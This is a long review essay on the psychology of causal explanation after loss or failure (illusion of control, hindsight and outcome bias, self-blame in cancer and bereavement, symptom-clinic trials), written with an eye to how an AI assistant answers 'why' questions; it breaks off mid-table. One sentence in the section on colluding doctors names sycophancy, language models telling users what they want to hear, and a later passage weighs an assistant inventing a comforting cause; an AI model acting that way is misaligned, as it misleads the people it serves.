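People can make up a rule to explain almost anything. In *People generate naïve theories to explain probabilistic outcomes* (Bosch, 2025), participants played a mock online game in which, for example, four out of six bananas lost the player ten points and the other two lost them nothing. Most participants made up a rule to explain the difference, such as that the bananas that lost them points were fresher, whether or not the rule predicted anything. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that people do this than of how often they do.

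Rules like this are easy to find because there are so many features to choose from. Suppose each banana has 20 visible yes-or-no features, such as being large or spotted, and that each feature has a 50% chance of being present and is unrelated to the price. Any one feature has a 1 in 32 chance of exactly separating the four costly bananas from the two free ones, but there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 does. The year before an illness has far more than 20 features, and the patient's explanation usually has to fit only one case.

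Some of the causes people consider are purposes. In three studies, Banerjee and Bloom (2014, *Why did this happen to me?*) examined whether people think significant life events happen for a reason. Those who believed in God thought so more strongly, but some non-believers also saw purpose in events. In the first two studies, people who scored higher on mentalizing (working out what others think and want) were more likely to believe in fate and to see purposes behind events in their own lives. Banerjee and Bloom infer that we explain events by intentions because we are so used to explaining people that way.

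Heywood and Bering interviewed British and American atheists and believers about important events in their lives (*Meant to be*, 2014). Half of the atheists gave at least one answer that appealed to a purpose, and more than three-quarters either did so or admitted feeling torn between such an answer and a naturalistic one. ProSocial World's *Meant to be* quotes a participant who had lost a job that same day and noticed themselves thinking that perhaps this was "meant to happen" so that a better job could follow.

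People without religious beliefs therefore probably see purpose in events too, but the reason is less clear. The link with mentalizing is only a correlation. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* instead links the tendency to see purpose with a basic way of learning which things go together, and finds no sign that poor reasoning causes it.

### How a cause gets accepted

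Psychologists study how people test a candidate cause with the contingency judgment task. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, who adapted it for language models, describe the usual version for people. Participants see between 20 and 100 cases one at a time, and each case states whether a patient took a pill and whether the patient recovered. They then rate how well the pill works from 0 to 100. The cases might add up like this:

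| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

The recovery rate is 40% with or without the pill, so the cases contain no evidence that the pill works. Many people still rate its effectiveness well above zero. The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common and when most of the cases include the supposed cause. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients take the pill and 80% of all patients recover, with or without it. A participant then sees 64 people take the pill and get better, and only 4 who neither took it nor recovered. It is easy to remember the 64 and overlook the 16 who recovered without the pill.

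The usual scoring counts any rating above zero as an illusion, which is too strict. Even with the 200 patients in the table, people can't rule out that the pill helps one person in ten. The scale also starts at zero, so hesitant answers can only raise the average. It is hard to defend a rating of 50, though one of 5 may reflect only caution.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes a study in which people with gambling problems overrated a made-up medicine in a task of this kind, although the task looked nothing like gambling. It also reports that instructions to think analytically weakened the illusion.

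Outside the laboratory, people rarely have all the data they need to judge whether one thing causes another. A man who blames his bowel cancer on the stress of his divorce knows of one stressed person with cancer, himself. To test the idea, he would need to know how many equally stressed men did not get bowel cancer, and how often men who were not under stress did.

### The illusion of control

People also too readily believe they influenced an outcome themselves, which psychologists call the illusion of control. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer and Jane Roth, participants predicted 30 coin tosses. The researchers fixed the feedback so that everyone was told they were right 15 times, but some participants had most of their successes early, some had them late, and others had them in no particular order. Those with early successes remembered more correct guesses, expected more in the next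 100 tosses and rated themselves as better at predicting.

Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, object that none of those questions asked about control. Someone who misremembers 15 correct guesses as 18 will also predict more correct guesses in future, without believing they can influence the coin. Of the five earlier experiments on the timing of successes, four found the strongest illusion of control after early successes and one found it after late ones. In their own experiment, 334 people bet on free kicks by a computerised footballer, and everyone won 8 times out of 48. The group whose wins became more frequent towards the end credited their own skill most, though the groups did not differ in their estimates of how often they had won. So people do sometimes see skill in a lucky run, but it isn't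 settled whether early or late wins strengthen that belief more.

An even better-known experiment by Langer, also from 1975, is more open to doubt. She sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting 27 choose their ticket and giving the other 26 no choice. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. Psychologists took this to mean that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win. But the workers who chose may also have wanted to avoid the regret of selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win.

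Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people, and registered their plans in advance. Choosing made very little difference. In some of the later experiments, where a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, a minority thought the box they chose was more likely to contain it. But they had thought so before they chose, which was presumably why they picked it. Clark and Wohl accept this result but think much of Langer's idea still holds. Lottery players who bet on their children's birthdays already believe those numbers are special, and choose them for that reason.

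A person's involvement can also affect how fair a random result seems. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* reports 11 studies in which 5,925 participants competed for an outcome decided by a coin flip. Losers thought the process was less fair, and liked their opponent less, if the opponent had flipped the coin.

### Credit for success and blame for failure

The causes people accept also depend on whether the outcome was good. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies of the self-serving bias, the tendency to explain good events, more than bad ones, by causes that are internal, lasting and wide in their effects. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large. It was 1.05 in American samples and 0.30 in Asian ones, although *Self-enhancement mentality or cognitive preferences* (2025)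 warns against treating different Asian cultures as one group.

Athletes show the bias too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) found an average difference of 0.62 standard deviations in how athletes explained their own successes and failures. It also found signs that some studies with weaker results had gone unpublished. Most of the effect probably doesn't come from blaming luck. *Self-Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* (Mullen and Riordan) found a moderate self-serving effect when athletes cited ability but only a small one when they cited luck. Some of the difference may also be accurate, since a strong player may need bad luck to lose.

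The bias was only 0.21 in the samples with depression that Mezulis and colleagues included. An assistant therefore can't assume that someone who asks about a failure is looking for an excuse. The caterer may be too ready to blame either the merger or herself.

### Why the outcome then seems obvious

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to see it as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) is the classic demonstration of this hindsight bias. Participants read about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read no outcome, and each of the other four groups read that a different one had occurred. On average, the group that read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, and the group that read that the British had won gave it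 57%. In two further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to them if they had not known, and how likely it had seemed to others who did not know. Most were unaware that the knowledge had affected them.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations in 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may be the same experiment, because its title and result are so similar.

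The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but often modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.17. The findings also depend on what researchers measure. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable after it happened than before. So the caterer might misremember how worried she had been about her client and still say that the merger was unforeseeable.

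Even someone who remembers the odds may judge a decision by its result, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man died. They knew the 8% figure in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from his death.

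Of the last eight students, seven said that outcomes should not count, but on average those seven still showed the bias. The bias also appeared in another experiment, where students rated a man's choice between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

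This is one of the findings that have held up best. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effects were between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study, where the students could remember and repeat their earlier ratings. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said the outcome should not matter.

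### The case for looking for causes

Some of what looks like bias is learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two balls of each colour, putting each one back, and then draws another blue one. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the probability of blue was 50% before the fifth draw and is 57% after it, so someone who now thinks blue was more likely than it had seemed is right. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which people who learned the true values for some objects showed hindsight bias, but also made better estimates for new objects of the same kind.

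Baron and Hershey likewise defend judging decisions by their results when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. If all we know is that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. Results are especially useful when the people responsible have reasons to hide what they knew. Judging by results was a mistake for the students only because they already had all the relevant information, which people outside experiments rarely have.

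People who look for causes also find real ones. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz questioned the mothers of babies born with severe limb defects and traced the defects to thalidomide, a sedative that many of them had taken early in pregnancy. Any one family could easily have seen the birth as terrible luck. If Lenz had accepted that explanation, more pregnant women would have taken the drug.

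Missing a real cause can also do more harm than acting on a false one. Suppose someone comes out in hives and struggles to breathe an hour after eating prawns. If another reaction would be 50 times as bad as giving up prawns needlessly, avoiding prawns is worthwhile whenever the chance that they were the cause is above 1/51, or about 2%. A person who acts on many suspicions like this will usually be wrong but still be better off than someone who waits for proof.

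This is an argument for precautions, which don't require believing that the prawns were the cause. Someone can avoid prawns until an allergy test and still say that the ones they ate were probably harmless. The argument also applies only when the precaution has few drawbacks, which is often not the case when the suspected cause is a person. If the man with bowel cancer decides that his former wife caused it by divorcing him, the belief won't protect him from anything, and it may do their children a good deal of harm.

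## How causal explanations affect people after a loss or failure

Attribution theorists expected people to cope better with a misfortune once they had found a cause for it, because a cause would help them understand it and feel able to prevent another. If they were right, an assistant that says "nobody knows" withholds some comfort, and one that invents a cause may do some good.

In 1977 the psychologists Ronnie Bulman and Camille Wortman interviewed 29 people whom serious accidents had left paralysed. All of them had asked "why me?", and 28 had an answer. Each patient's social worker and nurse rated how well the patient was coping. According to Wellman's *Coping with Misfortune*, patients who blamed themselves coped better and those who blamed someone else coped worse. The usual interpretation is that people who blame themselves still feel in control of their lives.

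This famous study is weak evidence. In a group of 29, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.7. The staff may also have rated angry patients as coping badly because they found them harder to like. Patients who thought their accident was avoidable coped worse, which is odd if self-blame helps by making people feel that they can avoid another accident.

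### Women with breast cancer

Taylor, Lichtman and Wood interviewed 78 women from one medical practice in Los Angeles for *Attributions, Beliefs About Control, and Adjustment to Breast Cancer* (1984). They measured how well each woman had adjusted by combining ratings from her, her doctor and the interviewer with standard questionnaires on mood and well-being. Of the women, 95% had a theory about what caused their cancer, compared with 63% of the relatives and friends the researchers also asked. The women's most common theories were stress (41%), a specific carcinogen (32%), heredity (26%) and diet (17%), and 10% blamed a blow to the breast.

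The 95% figure is probably too high, because the interviewers began by saying that many people with cancer, if not all, develop some theory about it. Even then, only 65% of the women offered one at first. Only 28% said the cause had mattered to them when they were diagnosed, and 41% said it mattered at the time of the interview.

Women with a theory about the cause were no better adjusted than the few without one, and no particular theory was linked to better adjustment. When the women rated 22 possible causes, only one rating (for "a specific stressor") correlated significantly with adjustment, and about one would be expected to by chance. With about 70 women, the study could rule out only fairly strong links. It would have missed a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time.

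The researchers also asked each woman whether she held herself, someone else, the environment or chance responsible. Chance was the most common answer, at 49%, followed by the woman herself, at 41% (some women gave more than one answer). Those who answered "chance" were neither better nor worse adjusted than the rest. This is some of the most relevant evidence for an assistant because it gives no sign that believing in chance harms people.

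People seldom name chance as the cause unless someone offers it as an answer. *Self-reported causes of cancer among 6881 survivors with 6 tumour types* (Vlooswijk, Husson and colleagues, 2021) used a Dutch registry in which survivors wrote down what they thought were the three main causes of their illness. Only 7% mentioned chance or luck, while 21% wrote that they didn't know, 19% named something in their lifestyle and 12% named stress. Among survivors of bowel cancer, 13% named stress and 5% chance, so a man who blames his bowel cancer on his divorce is not unusual. The Dutch and American groups differ in many ways, but the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap between them. Even in Los Angeles, chance was not among the common answers when the women described their theories in their own words.

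### Control over what happens next

Beliefs about the present were more closely related to adjustment than beliefs about the cause. Taylor and colleagues asked the women whether they themselves could influence the course of their cancer, such as whether it came back, and whether anyone else could, usually their doctors. This table gives each group's average adjustment score, in standard deviations from the average for all the women.

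| | Others have control | Others have little control |
|---|---|---|
| "I have control" | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| "I have little control" | −0.13 | −0.62 |

The women who believed in both kinds of control scored about one standard deviation higher than those who believed in neither. Even among women who thought they could do little themselves, those who trusted the doctors were better adjusted. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for prognosis, so it can't be explained only by healthier women being more hopeful. But a woman who is coping well for other reasons may also feel more in control, and a single interview cannot show which came first.

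The result may not apply to grief either. Wortman and Boerner point out in *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss* that nothing survivors do to cope can alter a death, whereas many other stressful situations can change. A woman with cancer can take her medicine and go to her check-ups, but a bereaved father has nothing comparable to control unless he has other children to protect.

### Blaming someone else

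Taylor and colleagues found that women who held another person more responsible were adjusting worse, with a correlation of −0.29. This was the only type of blame they linked to worse adjustment, and Bulman and Wortman had also found it harmful. The link appeared only in the more detailed questionnaire. In the interview, only about eight women named another person. They were mostly angry at a doctor who had not given the right treatment in time, or at a husband or former husband whose behaviour, they thought, had caused the stress that gave them cancer.

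*Acute and chronic distress and posttraumatic stress disorder* (1997), a larger study of road accidents, had similar results. It followed 130 people injured in serious crashes and 43 others for comparison. Two to three weeks after the crash, injured people had more intrusive thoughts than the comparison group, regardless of who had been responsible. Six and twelve months later, only the injured people who held someone else responsible were still more distressed than the comparison group.

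The drivers who were responsible for their own crashes blamed themselves more and recovered better, but within that group, those who blamed themselves most were the most distressed. Something else about being responsible must explain the better recovery. Perhaps it helps that a driver who fell asleep at the wheel can decide never to drive tired again, whereas a driver hit by a stranger at a green light has no similar way to prevent another crash. People hit by someone else may also face months of insurance claims and court hearings.

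Blaming someone else can also be correct. In *Parental understanding and self-blame following sudden infant death* (2016), Garstang, Griffiths and Sidebotham describe a baby who stopped breathing in front of witnesses, went home from hospital a few days later without an explanation, and died soon afterwards. The parents had good reason to ask whether the hospital had made a mistake. A link between blame and distress doesn't justify hiding someone else's fault from people who ask about it, but it does suggest that accusing someone without evidence is worse than inventing another kind of cause.

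### Blaming what one did and who one is

Bulman, writing later as Janoff-Bulman, distinguished two kinds of self-blame to try to explain why it sometimes seemed to help. Behavioural self-blame means blaming something one did, such as eating badly, and characterological self-blame means blaming the kind of person one is. She expected behavioural self-blame to help, because people can change what they do, and characterological self-blame to make people feel helpless.

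Glinder and Compas (1999), in *Self-Blame Attributions in Women With Newly Diagnosed Breast Cancer*, tested this with 76 women in Vermont. They asked about both kinds of self-blame at diagnosis and three and six months later, and measured anxiety and depression at those times and after a year. Most did not blame themselves. Among those who did, neither kind seemed to help. Women who blamed their behaviour more were also more distressed at each of the three interviews.

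Characterological self-blame looked worse in the long run. Women who blamed their character at three months were more distressed at six months and at a year, even after the researchers adjusted for distress at diagnosis and for behavioural self-blame. Behavioural self-blame at three months also predicted later distress, but only when the researchers analysed it alone. Many women reported both kinds, so the study can't separate their effects very well.

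The adjustment for earlier distress was also incomplete, because it covered distress at diagnosis but not at three months, when the women answered the question about blame. A woman who was calm at diagnosis might become depressed during chemotherapy, say at three months that she was the kind of person bad things happen to, and still be depressed at six months. The analysis would count her as evidence that self-blame predicts distress. To show that self-blame increases distress, researchers would have to compare women who were equally distressed when they answered the question.

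### When distress comes first

The same study, by Glinder and Compas, provides good evidence that distress leads to self-blame. Women who were more distressed at diagnosis blamed their character more three months later. How much they had blamed it at diagnosis barely predicted how much they blamed it at three months. One would expect this if such blame were partly a symptom of depression, which often makes people feel guilty and worthless.

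The psychologists Geraldine Downey, Roxane Silver and Camille Wortman followed parents whose babies had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the diagnosis doctors give when a full investigation finds no cause. According to *Guilt in Bereavement* (Stroebe, Stroebe and colleagues, 2014), parents who blamed themselves were more distressed at the time, but their self-blame did not predict later distress. Downey and her colleagues concluded in 1990 that self-blame did not cause poor adjustment. Stroebe and colleagues object that the study may have measured blame too early, since many newly bereaved people have harsh thoughts about themselves that soon fade. They also note that it measured general distress and not grief.

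One study followed 30 widows and 30 widowers in southern Germany from about six months after the death until two years after it. It distinguished self-blame from regret, which covered statements such as "I often wish I could turn the clock back and do things differently". People who blamed themselves more had more symptoms of grief and depression at the start of the study. Regret was not linked to these symptoms once the researchers controlled for self-blame. People can apparently wish they had acted differently without suffering more, provided they don't also blame themselves for the death.

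Stroebe and colleagues also report that self-blame was associated with slower recovery from grief, and suggest that it may be a cause. But their figures seem to show the opposite. Grief scores fell over time, so their trend was negative, and the coefficient linking self-blame to that trend is also negative. That would normally mean that grief fell faster in people who blamed themselves, as one might expect of people who started with more of it. Either the sign or the description may be wrong. The self-blame scale also included the item "I often wish I could have died instead of him", which sounds more like grief than blame. Including it would make self-blame and grief look more closely linked than they are.

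Two earlier studies by Nigel Field and colleagues, which Stroebe and colleagues review, more strongly support the idea that self-blame prolongs grief. Field's team asked widows and widowers to speak aloud to their late spouses, and judges rated how much self-blame they expressed. Those who expressed more had more symptoms of grief at 14 months, and in a follow-up up to five years after the death, even after adjustment for their earlier symptoms. Self-blame may therefore both result from grief and help prolong it.

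Newer work also leaves the direction of cause unclear. *Cancer-related illness perceptions and causal attributions among adolescents and young adults* (Darabos, Desbiens and McHugh, 2025) surveyed 69 cancer patients aged 14 to 38. Those who attributed their cancer to their lifestyle were more depressed than the others, and those who attributed it to stress were both more depressed and more anxious. The 20 who named chance were slightly less anxious than the rest, but the difference was not significant. The researchers compared five causes on six outcomes, and four of the 30 differences were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. They accept that depression may have led people to blame themselves. Anxious patients also have a reason to name stress, since they know they are under it.

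### Thinking "if only"

Many bereaved people go over ways the death might not have happened. In 1995 Christopher Davis and colleagues reported two studies of such thoughts. One was of people who had lost a spouse or child in a road accident four to seven years earlier, and the other was of parents whose babies had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). In both studies, people mostly imagined changing something they themselves had or hadn't done, even though another driver was often to blame for the road accidents. People who had these thoughts more often were more distressed, even when the researchers allowed for how much they thought about the death in general.

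An "if only" thought can be true and still be no basis for blame. Suppose a man keeps his wife talking at the door for two minutes, and she then dies in a collision with a lorry on her way to work. Without the delay, she would have passed the junction before the lorry reached it. If he tells an assistant that she would be alive if he had let her go, the assistant can't honestly deny it. But it can say that, as far as anyone could have known, the delay made her journey no more dangerous, because a two-minute delay is as likely to prevent a collision as to cause one.

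### Searching for a meaning

Counsellors have often assumed that everyone searches for meaning in a sudden loss, that most people find it, and that they need it to recover. *Searching for Meaning in Loss* (Davis, Wortman and colleagues, 2000) tested these assumptions with data from 124 parents who had lost a baby and 93 adults who had lost a spouse or child in a road accident. Fewer than half of each group had found any meaning, even more than a year later. A good number had never looked for one and seemed relatively well adjusted.

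Davis and colleagues report that people who had found a meaning were doing better than those who had searched without success, but were still searching just as keenly. This gives little support to the idea that a satisfying answer ends the search.

*Finding meaning in chronic illness and its relationship to psychological well-being* (Purc-Stephenson and Edwards, 2024) reports an online survey of 317 adults with inflammatory bowel disease, a lasting illness with no known single cause. About 85% had asked "why me?". In all, 122 people had an explanation, 67 were still searching, and 128 had found no meaning or were not looking for one. Those still searching scored highest for negative feelings, averaging 26.0, compared with 22.1 for people with an explanation and 22.8 for the remaining group. They were also the least satisfied with their lives.

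The search may not have made them unhappy. They had somewhat worse symptoms than the others, and a bad month could easily make someone both miserable and keen to know why they were ill. The people who had found a meaning also reported more personal growth, but this result is partly circular, because 54 of the 122 had explained their illness as a spur to personal growth.

Purc-Stephenson and Edwards found that the type of explanation participants gave (personal growth, their own past behaviour, God, genes or chance) made no difference to their well-being. Only five people answered "chance", though, so the survey provides almost no evidence about whether that answer is as good as the others.

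### Parents who want to know why

For parents whose baby has died, an explanation may matter more. Garstang and colleagues studied 21 English families some months after a sudden infant death, and most of the parents badly wanted to know why it had happened. While they waited for the post-mortem results, often for four months or more, some invented causes. One mother wondered whether she had somehow poisoned her son. Parents were relieved when there was a medical cause, but some whose baby had died of SIDS felt cheated because no one could fully explain the death.

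Known risks for SIDS include smoking by the parents and sleeping with the baby on a sofa. Doctors used to tell parents that nothing they did had contributed. In a study by Garstang and colleagues, some paediatricians still avoided the subject because they feared that parents would blame themselves, but the researchers found no sign that telling parents about these risks led to self-blame. Three mothers blamed themselves completely, including two whose babies had died of medical causes. All three had very high scores for anxiety and depression, so their guilt may have come more from their state of mind than from what they had been told.

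This evidence is reassuring, but it comes from a small share of the families the researchers hoped to reach. Paediatricians never mentioned the study to 32 families, sometimes because they worried about upsetting them further. The parents most hurt by learning the truth may well be among those who did not take part. Withholding the truth can also do harm, because parents who never learn about a risk may expose their next baby to it.

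One mother accepted "some responsibility" for her son's death but said this was different from being guilty. Others were glad of the SIDS diagnosis because they took it to mean that nothing could have prevented the death, although the case records listed risks they could have avoided. An assistant that told them "it was just chance" would support that mistake. It could truthfully say that most babies exposed to the same risks survive and that no one could have known their baby would die.

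How a child dies affects how much the parents blame themselves. *Feelings of Blameworthiness and Their Associations With the Grieving Process* found that about half of the parents who lost a child to suicide or drugs blamed themselves little or not at all, compared with more than three-quarters of those whose child died of natural causes or in an ordinary accident. Even after a natural death, 5 of the 24 parents felt at least somewhat to blame. A parent may therefore feel guilty even if no one has suggested a reason to.

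### What founders blame

Founders of failed companies tend to blame business problems and seldom mention luck. In 2014 the research firm CB Insights analysed 101 accounts of why start-ups had failed, many of them written by founders. The most common reasons were that nobody needed the product (42%), that the company ran out of cash (29%) and that it had the wrong team (23%). Founders often write these accounts partly for future investors and employers, to whom "we learned that nobody wanted it" sounds better than "we were unlucky". Running out of cash also describes a failure more than it explains it.

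A founder's explanation may matter most for what she does next. In *Dealing with Failure* (2015), J. P. Eggers and Lin Song studied founders who had started more than one company. Those whose earlier company had failed were more likely to start the next one in a different industry, and founders who switched did worse. Eggers and Song argue that failed founders blame the industry and leave it, so they can no longer use much of what they learned. If the caterer decides that catering is a hopeless business and opens a gift shop, knowing how to price a wedding will no longer help her.

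Founders don't switch industries at random. Some leave because their industry really is in decline, and others because no one in it will work with them again. Either group might have done badly whether they switched or stayed. Whether a founder switches is also only indirect evidence of what she blames.

Yamakawa, Peng and Deeds looked at blame more directly in *Rising From the Ashes* (2015), a survey of Japanese founders who had failed and started again. Those who blamed themselves for the failure had faster-growing companies the second time, perhaps because they corrected their mistakes. But the founders were looking back, and one whose new company is doing well can more easily admit that the first failure was her fault. The survey also left out founders who were discouraged by failure from starting another company, including any who gave up because they blamed themselves so much.

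None of this makes self-blame good advice for the caterer. If she charged too little, she can raise her prices without blaming herself, and if her prices were right, blaming herself might lead her to change them.

### If the findings hold for an assistant

In nearly all of these studies, people came up with the explanations themselves, whereas an assistant would be supplying one. The best test would be to give people different true explanations at random and see how they felt months later. Vlooswijk and colleagues cite two studies in which a few meetings with a psychologist changed how heart-attack patients thought about their illness, and the patients went back to work sooner. They know of no similar attempt to change what cancer survivors believe about the cause of their cancer. So nobody yet knows how much good or harm it does to tell someone that their cancer was mostly chance.

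The evidence weakens the case for inventing a cause to comfort someone. No particular cause reliably went with feeling better, so an assistant that made one up would be dishonest for the sake of a benefit that researchers have mostly failed to find. It might also lead people to blame themselves or someone else, and in these studies both kinds of blame usually went with more distress.

When a real cause is something the person did, an assistant should describe the act and not judge the person. A caterer can check and act on "You priced these events below cost," whereas "You're not cut out for business" blames her character and can't be confirmed from her accounts. The studies give some reason to suspect that blaming character does more lasting damage, though they don't prove it, and an assistant can avoid doing so without leaving out anything true.

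The results on control suggest that the man with bowel cancer may get more from hearing what his doctors can do now than from a long discussion of causes, but only if what he hears is true. If an assistant told him that a strict diet would stop the cancer from coming back, he might feel more in control for a while. If the cancer then came back, he would have a new reason to blame himself.

Some people may need to talk more than they need an explanation. Lepore, Silver and colleagues found that among mothers who had lost a baby to SIDS, early intrusive thoughts predicted later depression in those who felt unable to talk about the death. If such a mother asks an assistant why her baby died, a complete and accurate answer could still be unhelpful if it leaves no room for her to say more. Other people don't want to discuss the cause at all, and the research gives no reason to think they are avoiding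 something they need. If a widower asks only how to close his wife's bank account, the assistant should just help him with that.

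## How counsellors and clinicians answer when people ask why

Doctors, therapists and genetic counsellors have to answer "why" questions even when the evidence is thin. Researchers have tested some of these professionals' methods in randomised trials, which avoid many of the problems of the studies on blame and coping. But the trials tested whole treatments, and explaining was only one part of each.

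### Symptoms that tests don't explain

Many people have pain, dizziness or exhaustion for years while every test comes back normal. Salmon, Peters and Stanley (1999), in *Patients' perceptions of medical explanations for somatisation disorders*, studied how doctors in and around Liverpool explained such symptoms to patients who had had them for at least a year. An interviewer asked the patients what their doctors had told them and wrote down their answers. The researchers then randomly selected 68 of these records and sorted the explanations by how the patients had experienced them.

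Most of the explanations were rejecting, meaning the patient felt the doctor was denying that the symptoms were real. One patient thought that doctors don't know the cause but can't admit it, "so they say it's nothing". Telling a patient that "nothing is wrong" is worse than giving no answer, because normal test results don't support that claim. Some patients then stopped telling the doctor about new symptoms, which could be dangerous if one of them were serious. *It´s incredible how much I´ve had to fight* (2017) contains similar accounts from people with ME (chronic fatigue syndrome). One woman said that hospital doctors asked her, before she had said a word, whether she was a "stressed housewife" type.

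Other explanations were colluding, meaning the doctor simply agreed with the patient's own theory. One patient found a book about ME in a library and asked the doctor whether that was the problem. The doctor replied that he had been thinking the same. Patients accepted such answers but trusted the doctor less, because they wondered why he hadn't said so before. The doctor's agreement adds no evidence for the theory, and if the theory is wrong, he has endorsed an invented cause. Language models can make the same mistake through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear or to accept users' framing uncritically.

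The few empowering explanations described a mechanism the patient could picture, removed blame and gave the patient something to do. For example, a doctor told one patient that tensing up kept their neck hurting. This kind of explanation comes closest to a useful answer, but the researchers did not check whether the explanations were true or measure whether these patients got better. An explanation can feel empowering even when the cause is invented. One satisfied patient had learned that depression comes from an "imbalance" in the synapses, but later research has found little support for a simple chemical imbalance as the cause.

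### The Symptoms Clinic trial

*Effectiveness of a symptom-clinic intervention delivered by general practitioners* (Burton, Mooney and Sutton, 2024) tested a treatment built around explanation. Patients had up to four consultations with a specially trained GP, the first lasting about 50 minutes. The doctor took a full history and made clear that the symptoms were real. Doctor and patient then worked out an explanation together and used it to choose something to try. A doctor might explain that the nervous system can get stuck in "overdrive" after an injury or a frightening time, and suggest slow breathing to calm it. At the end they discussed what the patient had learned.

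The researchers randomly assigned 354 people to the clinic plus their usual care or to usual care alone. A year later, the patients rated their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 30. Both groups started at about 15. The clinic group averaged 12.2 and the usual-care group 14.1, and the difference after adjustment was 1.8 points. About a fifth of the participants did not provide a final score.

The psychologist Joan Crawford and the public health researcher David Tuller objected in a letter to *The Lancet* that 1.8 is below 2.3, the smallest difference that would usually matter to a patient. The patients also knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, so hope or gratitude could have produced the result. Crawford and Tuller thought an honest "we do not know" could easily have done as well. Burton and his colleagues replied that this answer would underestimate what science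 can now explain and leave patients and doctors feeling hopeless. Tuller (2025), in *Trial By Error*, reprints the letter and the reply.

The objection about the average is weaker, because an average can hide large benefits for a minority. *Multiple Symptoms Study 3* (Burton, 2025) reports that for every five people the clinic treated, one extra person improved by 4.6 points, twice the threshold. The objection about bias is harder to answer. The difference between the groups grew between six and twelve months, which would be unexpected if patients were just pleased by the attention, but this doesn't rule out bias. The clinic also made no major difference to how often people saw doctors or had tests.

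The trial can't show whether "we do not know" would have worked as well, because no group spent 50 minutes with a sympathetic doctor who said that. The two replies also conflict less than the letters suggest, since a doctor can say that nobody knows what started the pain and still explain how pain can persist after an injury has healed.

*Explanation for symptoms and biographical repair in a clinic* (Sanders, Fryer and colleagues, 2024) draws on recordings of the consultations and interviews with other patients. Many patients had spent years looking for a cause. After the clinic, most of those who found it helpful still couldn't name one, but they talked more about what to do. The explanation seemed necessary for this change. One patient said that if a GP had suggested mindfulness in an ordinary ten-minute appointment, they would have agreed politely and asked for their usual prescription.

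The explanations didn't always help. One patient accepted that the nervous system can amplify pain, but had pain in one specific place and asked, "Why doesn't it do it on that side?" A mechanism that affects the whole body can't explain why one side hurts and the other doesn't. Other patients became defensive or left when doctors offered an explanation before showing that they understood what the patients were going through.

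Sanders and colleagues describe the approach as pragmatic, because explanations were not judged by whether they accurately described the cause. This is a weakness if the aim is to be honest. In the recordings, the doctors often hedged with phrases such as "there's one theory". Without those hedges, some of their explanations would have implied more than the evidence could justify. A patient who says "that makes sense" finds the explanation acceptable, but this is no evidence that it is true.

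### The responsibility pie chart

Therapists who treat guilt have a different problem, because their patients usually arrive believing they caused the event themselves. Suppose a man's calf aches after he spends Saturday digging, and on Sunday his wife tells him to rest it. He then dies when a blood clot travels from his leg to his lungs. His wife tells a therapist that she is 90% responsible for his death.

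*Moving forward with the loss of a loved one*, a guide to cognitive therapy after a traumatic bereavement, describes how a therapist might respond. The patient lists everything else that contributed to the death and uses a pie chart to estimate how much each factor mattered. She estimates her own share last.

| Factor | Share |
|---|---|
| A tendency to form clots that nobody knew he had | 30% |
| A long flight the week before | 15% |
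| The fact that a clot can feel just like a strained muscle | 20% |
| A pharmacist who sold him a painkiller and didn't ask about the flight | 15% |
| His own decision not to see a doctor | 10% |
| Her advice to rest | 10% |

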